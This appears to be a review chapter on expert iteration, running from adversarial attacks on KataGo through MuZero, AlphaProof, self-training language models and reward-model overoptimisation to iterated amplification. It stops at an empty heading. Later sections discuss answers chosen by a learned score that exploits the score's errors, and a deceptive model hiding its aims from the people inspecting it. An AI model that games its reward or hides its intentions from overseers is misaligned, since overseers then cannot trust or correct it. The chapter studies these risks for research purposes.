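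For most of the game, KataGo's value output typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo's moves and its value output are both consistent with the ring being safe, so policy-value misalignment does not seem to be the main problem. Search repeats the mistake as long as its simulations end in positions that the network misjudges in the same way.

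This adversary needed much more training than the passing one, about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Most of that went to games against versions of KataGo that searched deeply. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's compute, already won 94 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Wang's team reports that Finbarr Timbers and colleagues independently trained a similar attack on a private copy of AlphaZero. The attack won 90 percent of games against the network alone and 65 percent when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits per move. Such weaknesses therefore do not come only from KataGo's additions to the method.

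### Other programs and human players

The cyclic adversary also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either program. These rates are low, but both programs are superhuman, and the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

Human players adapted the strategy far better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games, then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

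The human wins show that the adversary had found a plan that people can understand, vary and use against programs trained by different teams, not just one freak sequence of moves. As far as Wang's team know, enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo for years without exploiting this weakness, so it took a search by expert iteration to find it.

### What adversarial training repaired

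One reply to these results is that expert iteration corrects errors that come up in self-play, because losing a game lowers the value estimates that led to the loss. KataGo's developers applied this idea in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way.

This small change stopped the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits per move. But when Wang's team trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5 percent when it used 100,000. The adversary still used a ring, but played slightly differently.

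In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would not make and takes a large amount of compute to beat. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

The first defence was KataGo's own adversarial training, which by then included more kinds of cyclic position and took up a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training the defender for nine rounds, with 18 percent of the defender's games in each round played against the latest adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks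 learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large groups.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
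| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and relies on recapturing one, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. As a result, a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves this rule forbids. The attack became less effective when KataGo searched more.

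KataGo's developer added examples of the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training data in February 2024. The May 2024 network had trained on these examples, but a new cyclic adversary, which builds a larger and more elongated ring, still won 56 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits.

Nine rounds of adversarial training made attacks require more compute but did not make them impractical. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries it had trained against. The new adversary, using less than 5 percent of the defender's compute, won most games against it at 512 visits but almost always lost at 4,096. The last adversary in the series did much better against deep search, but used 26 percent of the defender's compute.

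The transformer result is evidence against convolution as the cause. Tseng's group trained the transformer only on its own self-play games, so it could not have copied the mistake from an older program. Even the original adversary, trained against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The group does not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or another design, would avoid the problem.

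The rings in these attacks differ in size, in shape and in the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. The networks learned to handle the rings they saw in training, but much of that learning did not carry over to the next variation. Learning to resist a known attack takes little compute, but defending against the whole family is harder. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues see faster ways of finding attacks as one route to a more robust program.

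### Lack of skill, wrong objective or a flaw in self-play?

The simplest interpretation is that KataGo plays to win but lacks the skill to judge one kind of position, and every human player has similar gaps. Its value estimate changes once the search reaches the capture, as one would expect if the estimate is meant to predict the winner. The corner-filling program would keep filling corners even after its search showed that it was losing.

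KataGo's losses to the adversary are hard to explain as a general lack of skill, because the adversary itself loses to amateurs. Later, stronger KataGo networks remained vulnerable, even with examples of the attack in their training data. General playing strength and resistance to attack seem to be partly separate, so progress in one does not guarantee progress in the other.

The attacks also fit the definition of an inner alignment failure. KataGo's learned value function predicts an almost certain win, the search chooses moves in line with that prediction, and KataGo loses. KataGo helps to build the ring because it evaluates the resulting position as favourable. However, the definition covers every error in a value function, including those of a beginner's program that nobody would call misaligned. In the stronger sense, where a system skilfully pursues something other than its training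 objective, none of the attacks is evidence of misalignment, since nothing suggests that KataGo values rings for their own sake.

Tseng's group consider self-play a likely cause, because the same weakness appears in programs with different networks from different teams. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning is unlikely to explore plans that both sides evaluate as bad. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but AlphaZero's training has no such guarantee. The attacks on KataGo are a clear counterexample to some researchers' argument that circular results should become rare among strong players of real games.

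Self-play alone does not explain the results of the defences, though. Nearly a fifth of the defender's games in the nine rounds of training were against an adversary, so it met many rings and received correct results for them, but it still failed on new ones. Image classifiers, which do not learn by self-play, also remain vulnerable to new attacks after training on old ones. Tseng's group therefore leaves open whether the weakness comes from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning in general.

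The evidence best fits the two explanations together. Self-play explains why KataGo did not correct the error in more than 50 million training games, and poor generalisation explains why supplying the missing positions removed only part of the error.

Other training methods might do better on the first count. DeepMind trained a population of different players against each other for the video game StarCraft II. Algorithms that aim for an unexploitable strategy have worked in poker and in the board game Stratego. Both Wang's and Tseng's groups recommend trying such methods in Go, but neither tested them.

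## Expert iteration where no game rules give the score

AlphaZero uses the coded rules of a game to determine which position follows each move during the search, and to determine the outcome z at the end of a game, which the value network learns to predict. Few tasks outside board games have exact rules for both. For other tasks, researchers have replaced the rules used in the search with a learned model, a physics simulator or a proof checker, and the game outcome with an answer key or a learned score.

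### Learned rules in MuZero

In 2019, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced MuZero, which searches without being given the rules. Its network has three parts:

- The representation function turns what the program has observed so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
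- The prediction function gives the policy p and the value v for a hidden state.

The search works much as in AlphaZero, except that each new node comes from the dynamics function. To train the network, the program picks a position from a stored game and runs the dynamics function through the next five moves of that game. At each step it compares three predictions with the record:

| Prediction | Training target |
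|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the program actually received at that step |
| Policy p | The search policy π from that point in the game |
| Value v, board games | The final result z |
| Value v, Atari games | The actual rewards over the next ten steps, plus the search's value estimate for what follows |

No part of the loss compares the hidden state with the real board. A hidden state can leave out a pawn without increasing the loss if the pawn never affects the reward, the policy or the value. The network therefore doesn't waste capacity on irrelevant detail, but there is also less to check the search against.

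Unlike AlphaZero's simulations, MuZero's never get a score from the rules. MuZero is given the legal moves only at the root, and its simulations can continue past the end of a game. If the dynamics function fails to record a piece correctly and the resulting hidden state has a high value, the selection rule sends more simulations there. Errors also accumulate along a line, so if each predicted move has a 2 percent chance of a serious mistake, about 18 percent of ten-move lines contain at least one.

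Real play corrects some of these errors. When MuZero chooses a move because of an impossible capture, the actual game continues without the capture, and training on that game lowers the prediction. Mistakes about moves that MuZero never plays can remain.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, it kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second. In Atari games, more search helped much less, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser's team suggested this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those that had produced its training data. This limits how much planning can improve the policy, because search finds improvements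 by considering play that differs from it.

### Formal proofs in AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. Users usually build a proof from tactics, short commands that reduce the current goal to simpler ones. Lean's kernel, a small program, then verifies the complete proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's method to Lean.

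| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The board | The current assumptions and the goals left to prove |
| Move | A legal move | A tactic, written as text, that Lean accepts |
| End | A finished game | A verified proof or disproof, or the end of the search budget |
| Score | Win, draw or loss | −1 for each tactic on the longest branch of the proof |
| Start | The opening position | One of about 80 million formal statements |

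A proof can branch. To prove "P and Q", the program must prove P and Q separately. If P takes three tactics and Q takes eight, the score from that point is −8 rather than −11, because only the longer branch counts. This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty, since two branches of six tactics score −6 while branches of ten and two score −10. The search also gives priority to the part that looks hardest, because the whole proof fails if any part does.

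The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the network samples a few at each position, and samples more if the search keeps returning there. There is no opponent to reply, so the program never has to commit to a tactic and can grow a single tree until it finds a proof or reaches its search limit.

AlphaProof's training targets also differ from AlphaZero's. The policy network learns the tactics that appear in completed proofs, rather than the search's visit counts as in AlphaZero, and the value network learns how many steps remained in those proofs. The program discards failed attempts, so the value network gets no direct training on dead ends.

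Self-play in chess produces new positions endlessly, but a theorem prover has to be given theorems to prove. Hubert's team used a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, with several translations of each. The program tries to prove some statements and disprove others, so false statements also yield training data. It concentrates on problems it solves only some of the time, and searches more after failures.

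Before this loop began, the 3-billion-parameter network had learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. The loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, and the translations took another 100,000. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search, so the network had learned much of what the search used to find.

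### Training on variants of one problem

For a problem that search cannot solve, AlphaProof runs the training loop again on that problem alone. Gemini writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. Promising variants are the starting point for more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of Lean statements. A copy of the network then trains by trying to prove or disprove them along with the original. Proofs of the easier variants provide training data that the original problem could not, because the program had never solved it.

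The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks: high-school competition problems (miniF2F), past IMO problems other than geometry, and problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Computation per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
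| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The smaller training budget is still 100 times the larger search budget, so the table doesn't show how much a search with the same budget would have achieved. The gains were also uneven. With variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6 percent of those in algebra, but only 20.3 percent of those in combinatorics.

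At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It trained for two to three days on variants of each one. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

Other provers have since done well with and without tree search. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, which uses MCTS, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, and that two agent systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a prover of AlphaProof's type with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation, and it solved 50.8 percent of miniF2F problems with up to 16 attempts at each. Seed-Prover, a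 large language model that writes proofs as text, reportedly solved 99.6 percent. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search can compete with large language models given equal computation.

### What a proof checker guarantees

If Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, is sound, then any theorem whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms, whatever network found the proof. A poor learned value can slow the search but cannot get a false statement accepted. This is a stronger guarantee than a win in Go, which shows only that the program beat one opponent.

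The guarantee covers the kernel, but a training loop also uses other software. Kripner and Straka found that the standard interface for running Lean from other programs accepted some invalid proofs. Expert iteration can amplify the effect of such a fault, because the search tries many tactics and training reinforces whatever passes. Kripner and Straka therefore export every proof as a standalone file and check it again. AlphaProof's environment temporarily marks some goals as solved so that the search can work on the others separately. Hubert and colleagues likewise recheck each finished proof with the standard Lean program and confirm that it uses only Lean's three usual axioms.

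The kernel also cannot detect when a formal statement differs in meaning from the original question. For example, no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but a direct translation of that sentence into Lean is false because Lean's mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0. A prover could correctly disprove the translation, and a user who saw only the verdict would draw the wrong conclusion.

On 50 representative IMO problems, a single attempt by AlphaProof's translator was right only 60 percent of the time, and only a third of the time in combinatorics. These errors do little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem still gives the program something to prove or disprove. At the IMO, the translations had to be accurate, so experts wrote them by hand.

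### Language models that learn from their own solutions

Hubert's team trained the translator itself in a loop. The model translated problems that experts had already written in Lean. If AlphaProof could prove the model's version equivalent to the experts' version, the team added the translation and the reasoning behind it to the training data.

In *STaR* (2022), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, a language model writes out its reasoning and an answer for many questions. The program keeps the solutions whose answers are correct, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. When the model gets a question wrong, the program gives it the correct answer, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), by Avi Singh and colleagues, introduced a similar method called ReST-EM, which samples many solutions to each mathematics or programming problem, filters them automatically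 and retrains the original model on those that pass.

In the terms of expert iteration, the model is the apprentice, and the expert is the same model with many attempts and an answer key. The target is

new probability of solution y ∝ p(y) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The target can contain only solutions that the model already produces. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, but one that solves it 0.1 percent of the time has only a 3 percent chance. Singh's group also found that when they repeated the loop on a fixed set of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and later rounds made the model worse.

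The answer key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40 percent of multiple-choice questions and guesses among five options on the rest. It gets another 12 percent right by luck. About 23 percent of the solutions that pass the filter then contain bad reasoning, and the model trains on these too.

### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, learned mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning with automatic checks of its final answers. DeepSeek's researchers had also tried to copy AlphaZero more closely. They prompted the model to divide its answers into steps, searched over the steps with MCTS guided by a value model, and trained both models on the results.

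The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives two reasons why improving a language model through Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) didn't work. First, text offers vastly more continuations than a chess position. DeepSeek limited how many each node could have, but the search then got stuck in poor solutions. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge unfinished reasoning accurately. The paper concludes that MCTS can improve answers when it has a good value model from the start, but that improving a language model repeatedly through its own search remains difficult. This conclusion comes from DeepSeek's experience, not from a controlled comparison.

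AlphaProof also chooses among unlimited pieces of text, so the number of continuations can't be the whole explanation. Lean rejects invalid tactics at once and reports exactly what remains to be proved, and each finished proof shows exactly how many steps remained at every point. The R1 team had no comparable feedback for ordinary prose.

Search has worked better where a program can check intermediate steps. In *rStar-Math* (2025), Xinyu Guan and colleagues had a model write each step with Python code and kept only the steps whose code ran. After four rounds of search and training, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 58.8 to 90.0 percent on a standard set of competition problems. The higher figure includes search at test time, so it does not measure only what the model learned. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that tree search helps most when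 the final result can be reliably checked, as in mathematics and programming.

### Search distillation in 2026

The chess-playing language model described earlier learned from its own analysis, but Bhaskar and colleagues also used Stockfish to check its moves. If all three moves the model proposes are mistakes, Stockfish replaces the worst one. After the search, Stockfish compares the old and new lines of play where they first differ, and the program discards the new explanation if its move there is worse or illegal.

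The model's estimated rating rose in six of the seven rounds. In the fifth it fell from 2,539 to 2,434, which may be noise, since each estimate comes from 32 games.

The model's written explanations were not as good as its moves. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated their use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations. Stockfish checks the moves but not the explanations. Bhaskar's group suggest that when the model describes a tactic that isn't on the board, the false description can pass into the combined explanation and then into the training data.

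Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, use board games to teach general reasoning. They train MuZero-like programs on several games and record the results of 50-simulation searches. They turn each record into text that compares the chosen move with an alternative and follows the likely reply. Before using a line, they replay it under the actual rules to remove any false positions a learned model might have introduced.

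Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter language model on these records raised its win rate from 15 to 45 percent in games it had not trained on. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the training data contained no mathematics problems. The size of the gain depended on the language model. This is distillation without the rest of the loop, because the improved language model never guides the search and the search programs don't change.

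### Packing shelves with a robot

A robot can place an object in too many ways for a search to list, and the robot has no exact rules for predicting what will happen next. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) run the search in a physics simulator. Their system, DISCO, starts from a policy trained to pick up and place single objects. It learns tasks such as packing a shelf, where a badly placed object can leave no room for later ones.

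In DISCO, the policy proposes grasps and placements, and the search tries more of them at nodes it visits often. An action's value is the fraction of lines searched after it that end in success, which is determined by a coded test of where the objects are. The policy trains on every physically possible action, whether or not it led to success, so that its proposals stay varied, and DISCO uses the value to choose among them.

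After training on 50 simulated shelf-packing tasks, DISCO solved 80.0 percent of new ones without searching, while the best competing method solved 20.0 percent. The policy alone improved from 13.3 to 46.7 percent over the rounds of training, and adding the value function raised the success rate to 80.0 percent. In object stacking, DISCO solved 66.7 percent of tasks, twice the best competing result. On a real robot, it packed a shelf in two of three trials and cleared a table in one of three, while the original policy failed all six. These trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that some of what DISCO learned in simulation transferred to the real robot.

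Saha's group also score partial progress to help the search. A different search that simply followed this score solved 28 percent of the shelf-packing training tasks, while DISCO solved them all. The group warn that a bad progress score can still mislead DISCO's search, and that the method depends on an accurate simulator. If the simulator has too much friction, for example, the search may find stacks that fall over in reality. Since DISCO trains only in simulation, more rounds would not correct this.

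The method also needs varied proposals from the starting policy, just as STaR needs at least an occasional correct solution. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that policies trained on 1,000 examples, with one action recorded per situation, learned only one of four good actions. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 hardly helped. Recording several actions for the same situation largely fixed the problem, and it also substantially improved expert iteration in a simulated truck-unloading task.

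### When a learned model gives the score

No program can check whether an essay is good or advice is helpful, so developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its output as the score. In expert iteration, the expert would then be the language model plus a search for the answers the reward model rates highest.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer also selects for errors in the score. Suppose the score of an answer is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers will have an average score of about 3.5 but an average true quality of only 1.8, so half of the apparent gain is error. True quality still rises with more samples here, but more slowly than the score. If the largest errors are more extreme than the largest differences in quality,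 true quality stalls or falls as the score rises, which is called overoptimisation. This can happen, for example, when a certain style of answer earns a very high score without being any good. Training on the selected answers then makes that style more common at the start of the next round.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, measured the effect. It is still the standard controlled experiment. Collecting human judgements of every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements and then selected answers by the proxy's score. As the selection became stronger, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

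For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the curve

R = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected answers from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao's group chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The table shows the formula's shape for α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are chosen here for illustration.

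| Answers sampled, n | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With reinforcement learning instead of sampling, the curve was R = d · (α − β · log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more training labels raised the peak. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

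Selecting the best of n answers and training on them is one round of expert iteration, and further rounds increase the distance. The experiment kept the proxy fixed and did not run such a loop. Its gold standard was also a model, so the size of the effect may differ for real human preferences.

Tree search can overoptimise a learned value in the same way. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues searched for solutions to mathematics problems, guided by a model that scored each step. On easy problems, more search eventually made the answers worse. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

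AlphaZero's search also exploits errors in its learned evaluation, but training on the results of finished games corrects many of them. A fixed reward model gets no such correction, so DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models when training R1's reasoning. Developers who need one can stop optimizing against it before answer quality peaks, if they can measure quality independently, or they can collect new judgements of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model.

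### Who or what supplies the final score

| Case | Source of the final score | Errors the loop can correct | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Coded rules of the game | Wrong values in positions that self-play reaches | Wrong values in positions that self-play avoids |
| MuZero | The real game, although the search uses learned rules | Wrong predictions about moves the program plays | Wrong predictions about moves it never plays |
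| AlphaProof | Lean's kernel | Bad tactics and wrong estimates of proof length, on problems it can sometimes solve | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |
| STaR and ReST-EM | An answer key or program tests | Solutions that lead to wrong answers | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Bhaskar's chess model | Stockfish | Bad moves and lines of play | False descriptions of good moves |
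| DISCO | A coded test of object positions in a simulator | Placements that block later ones | Differences between the simulator and the real world |
| Fixed reward model | A network trained on earlier judgements | Answers that the network scores low | Bad answers that the network scores high |

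## Iterated amplification: the same loop with human judgement

A learned reward model can score tasks that have no coded rules, but a loop trained on it also exploits its errors. In October 2017 Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested using a person's judgement instead, applied to small parts of a task. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) presented DeepMind's program as a proof of concept for a promising way to align AI systems with what people want.

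### The argument

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, and Christiano was concerned that nobody knows where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's training can be seen instead as a repeated cycle in which search improves the policy and the network copies the result. The cycle approaches a fixed point, a policy that search no longer changes. Christiano calls the improving step amplification and the copying step distillation.

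The argument then works like a proof by induction. Suppose a model's aims are roughly the same as a person's. If amplification makes the model more capable, distillation copies the result, and neither step changes its aims, the next model is more capable and has the same aims. After many rounds, the model might be far more capable than any person and still have roughly the aims that the person had at the start.

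Christiano thought that, outside games, letting the model "think longer" might work better than tree search as the amplification step. A person, or the model itself, breaks a question into pieces, copies of the model answer the pieces, and someone combines the answers. Tree search would be unsuitable because a strong search for plans that achieve a simple goal in the real world would find plans that score well and do harm.

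### The two loops side by side

| Step | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A network with random weights | A model that answers at random |
| Take a case | A position from self-play | A question |
| Amplify | Search runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network | A person asks copies of the model several subquestions and combines their answers |
| Record the target | The search policy π and the game result z | The person's final answer |
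| Distil | The network learns to predict π and z from the position | The model learns to predict the final answer from the question |
| Repeat | The new network guides the next search | The new model answers the next subquestions |
| Final test of success | The rules of the game | None outside the person's judgement |

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only simple questions, and the model learns to answer those. The person can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones. If the person consults two copies of the model on each question and the model imitates the person perfectly, it will act like one person after the first round, a team of three after the second and a team of 1,023 after the tenth. The limit of this process is an endless tree of people who consult one another, called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

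The finished model answers in one go, without having to work through the tree, just as AlphaGo Zero's network can pick a move without search. It may reach the answer in a completely different way from the person.

### Where the training signal comes from

According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the decisive difference is that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch. Amplification has no equivalent of the rules of Go for judging answers. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

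A person choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, for example, can't judge a whole design reliably, and waiting to see how it works out takes about ten years. But the person can ask separately about cost, usefulness and risks, and split each of those into smaller questions, down to the average waiting time on one route. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how much disruption during construction a faster route is worth. The hope is that the model learns these judgements along with the facts.

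The method requires that people can split a task into clearer parts and do very small instances of it themselves. Those small instances ground the method in reality. In the discussion below Christiano's post, one commenter points out that one player wins a simulated game of Go even if both move at random, so the game supplies information that doesn't depend on how good the policy is. A chain of consultations has no comparable source of information. Another comment concedes that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable.

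### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested whether such a loop is stable. They used five artificial tasks with known answers, withheld those answers from training, and replaced the person with a short hand-written algorithm that could split a question but could not solve it efficiently. The table simplifies the rules for the third and fourth tasks.

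| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Times consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of a permutation? | Apply it k/2 times, then k/2 times again, with one extra step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable x? | Look up its definition, f(y, z), find y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that vertex's label | 20,000 |
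| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all inputs of a given pattern? | Fix the first open digit as 0, then as 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

To find where the 13th power of a permutation sends an element x, the algorithm queries the model for where x goes after six applications, then for where that element goes after six more. It looks up the last step itself. The model learned sixth powers from questions split into third powers, and the algorithm can work out third powers by looking up single steps. These look-ups are always correct, so the process of splitting questions ends in known facts.

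The full rule for shortest paths looks much like policy improvement. To find the first step from x, the algorithm takes one candidate from the model and a second that is either another of the model's suggestions or a random neighbour. It checks that both are adjacent to x, uses the model to estimate their distances to the destination, and keeps the candidate with the shorter estimate. The model's suggestions act as a policy, its distance estimates act as a value function, and the random neighbour provides exploration.

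To consult the algorithm less often, the team trained a second network to imitate how it split questions and combined answers, and used that network to produce most of the training targets. They also answered subquestions with an average of the model's recent weights instead of the latest ones. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable. Tasks started at size 8 and grew towards 64, increasing whenever the model matched at least 85 percent of its targets.

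Amplification was compared with ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model is given the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, needing at worst modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. That difference matters more than the extra computation if people have to provide the examples.

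Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can usefully split interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn to imitate them doing it. The experiments also tested only whether answers were correct. They could not test whether copying would lose wider aims, because a short algorithm for tracing paths in a graph has none.

### Tests since 2018

In the best-known later test, by Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), a language model summarised short sections of books, then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the whole book. The results matched human-written summaries for about 5 percent of books. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counts this as an early success on a realistic task, and adds that good decomposition can make a model's written reasoning more faithful. But the model still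 summarised new books section by section, so the experiment tested splitting the task and using human judgement, without the final step of training a network to answer the large question directly.

This may be why *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody has yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Researchers have studied debate more, in which AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. In experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges do better with a debate than with a single adviser who is assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Human-AI Complementarity* notes that the benefit largely disappears when the AI systems have no knowledge that the judge lacks.

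Splitting questions has also become a way to get better answers from language models at inference time. A prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) sets up amplification with a model in the person's place. It has a planner break a problem into self-contained questions for other models, which never see the whole problem.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) gives reason for caution about how far such loops can go. It studies a language model that trains on problems in a small string-editing language, where an interpreter checks every solution exactly. Each round improved the model, but the gains did not accelerate. Given enough attempts per problem, the original model solved more problems than the trained one, so training had mostly made rare solutions common. Iterated amplification could in principle do better, because it combines several answers into one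 that no single attempt would produce. The main evidence that it can comes from the five tasks of 2018, which are very simple.

As of 2026, iterated amplification is still mostly a proposal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists it as one option for training AI systems on work that people can't easily check. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as an open question which tasks can be usefully split, and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they are.

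### Can distillation change the aims?

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that an arbitrary supervised learning step is not safe, and thought making it safe was the hardest part of the approach. Training compares the model's answers with the person's on the training questions. A model with different aims could give the same answers on those questions and behave differently elsewhere, like the maze program that learned to look for red things when every door was red.

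The reply in that discussion was to add adversarial training (searching for inputs on which the model fails), formal verification and tools for inspecting what a network computes. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes how these checks might fit into the loop. In one version, the person uses copies of the previous model to help inspect the new model for deceptive or dangerous behaviour whenever the training target changes. Another version includes the estimated chance of a catastrophe in the loss.

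The inspecting team is always at least as strong as the targets the model learned from, but Hubinger concedes that this may not be enough. The model could become stronger than its targets by finding a more compact way to compute them, and a deceptive model might hide its intentions even from a stronger inspector. Results from adversarial training in Go aren't encouraging either, since KataGo learned to resist known attacks but still lost to new variants.

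### Do small errors compound?

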